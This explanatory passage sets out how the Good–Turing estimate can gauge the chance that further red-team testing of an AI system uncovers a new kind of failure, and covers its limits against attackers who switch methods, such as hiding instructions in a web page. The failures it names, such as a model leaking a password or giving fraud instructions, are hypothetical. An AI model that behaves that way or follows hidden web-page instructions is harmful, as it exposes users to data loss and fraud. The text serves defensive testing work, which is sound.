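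### The chance of a new kind of failure

After a long test, a developer may want to know how likely further testing is to reveal something new. Suppose that 1,000 attempts produced failures of several kinds, such as leaking a password or giving instructions for fraud, and that 12 of these kinds appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt reveals a new kind is

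$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1{,}000} = 1.2\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of attempts.

An attempt picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 in 1,000 chance of showing a kind of failure that none of the other 999 show, because only 12 attempts produced kinds seen once. The next attempt is in nearly the same position, so its chance of showing a new kind is about the same. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.1 per cent for that chance.

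Alan Turing developed the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet found. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs to find faults in software. In his analogy, each input is an animal and the behaviour it triggers is its species. He tested this and related estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that the estimates' errors were fairly small and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

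The estimate is useful even when no test has found a fault. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the first fault would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals a fault can't exceed the chance that it reveals any new behaviour. The rule of three also gives a limit in this case, but it uses only the number of inputs, not the variety of behaviour they produced.

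The estimate depends on someone's judgement of which failures count as the same kind. If two of the 12 are the same failure in different words, only ten kinds appeared once and the estimate falls to 1.0 per cent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as different kinds makes the estimate too high, which is the safer error for a developer. The estimate also assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. Someone who keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it falls below 1 per cent will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

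The Good–Turing estimate fails for an attacker who changes method, because it assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If all 1,000 attempts were role-play prompts, the chance that the next role-play prompt reveals a new kind of failure is 1.2 per cent. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may find a new kind at the first attempt, since failures that role-play never causes could be common with this method. Böhme's results show that the estimate can still work when there is some adaptation, because his fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs. But he used the same fuzzer throughout, and the estimate covers only what that fuzzer could find.

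For the same reason, a lower estimate doesn't by itself indicate a better defence. An attack that repeats one trick soon stops finding new kinds of failure, so a defence tested only with that attack would have an estimate near zero. To compare two defences by their estimates, the tester has to run the same varied mixture of attacks on both. Even then, adding one new method to the mixture could raise the two estimates by different amounts.
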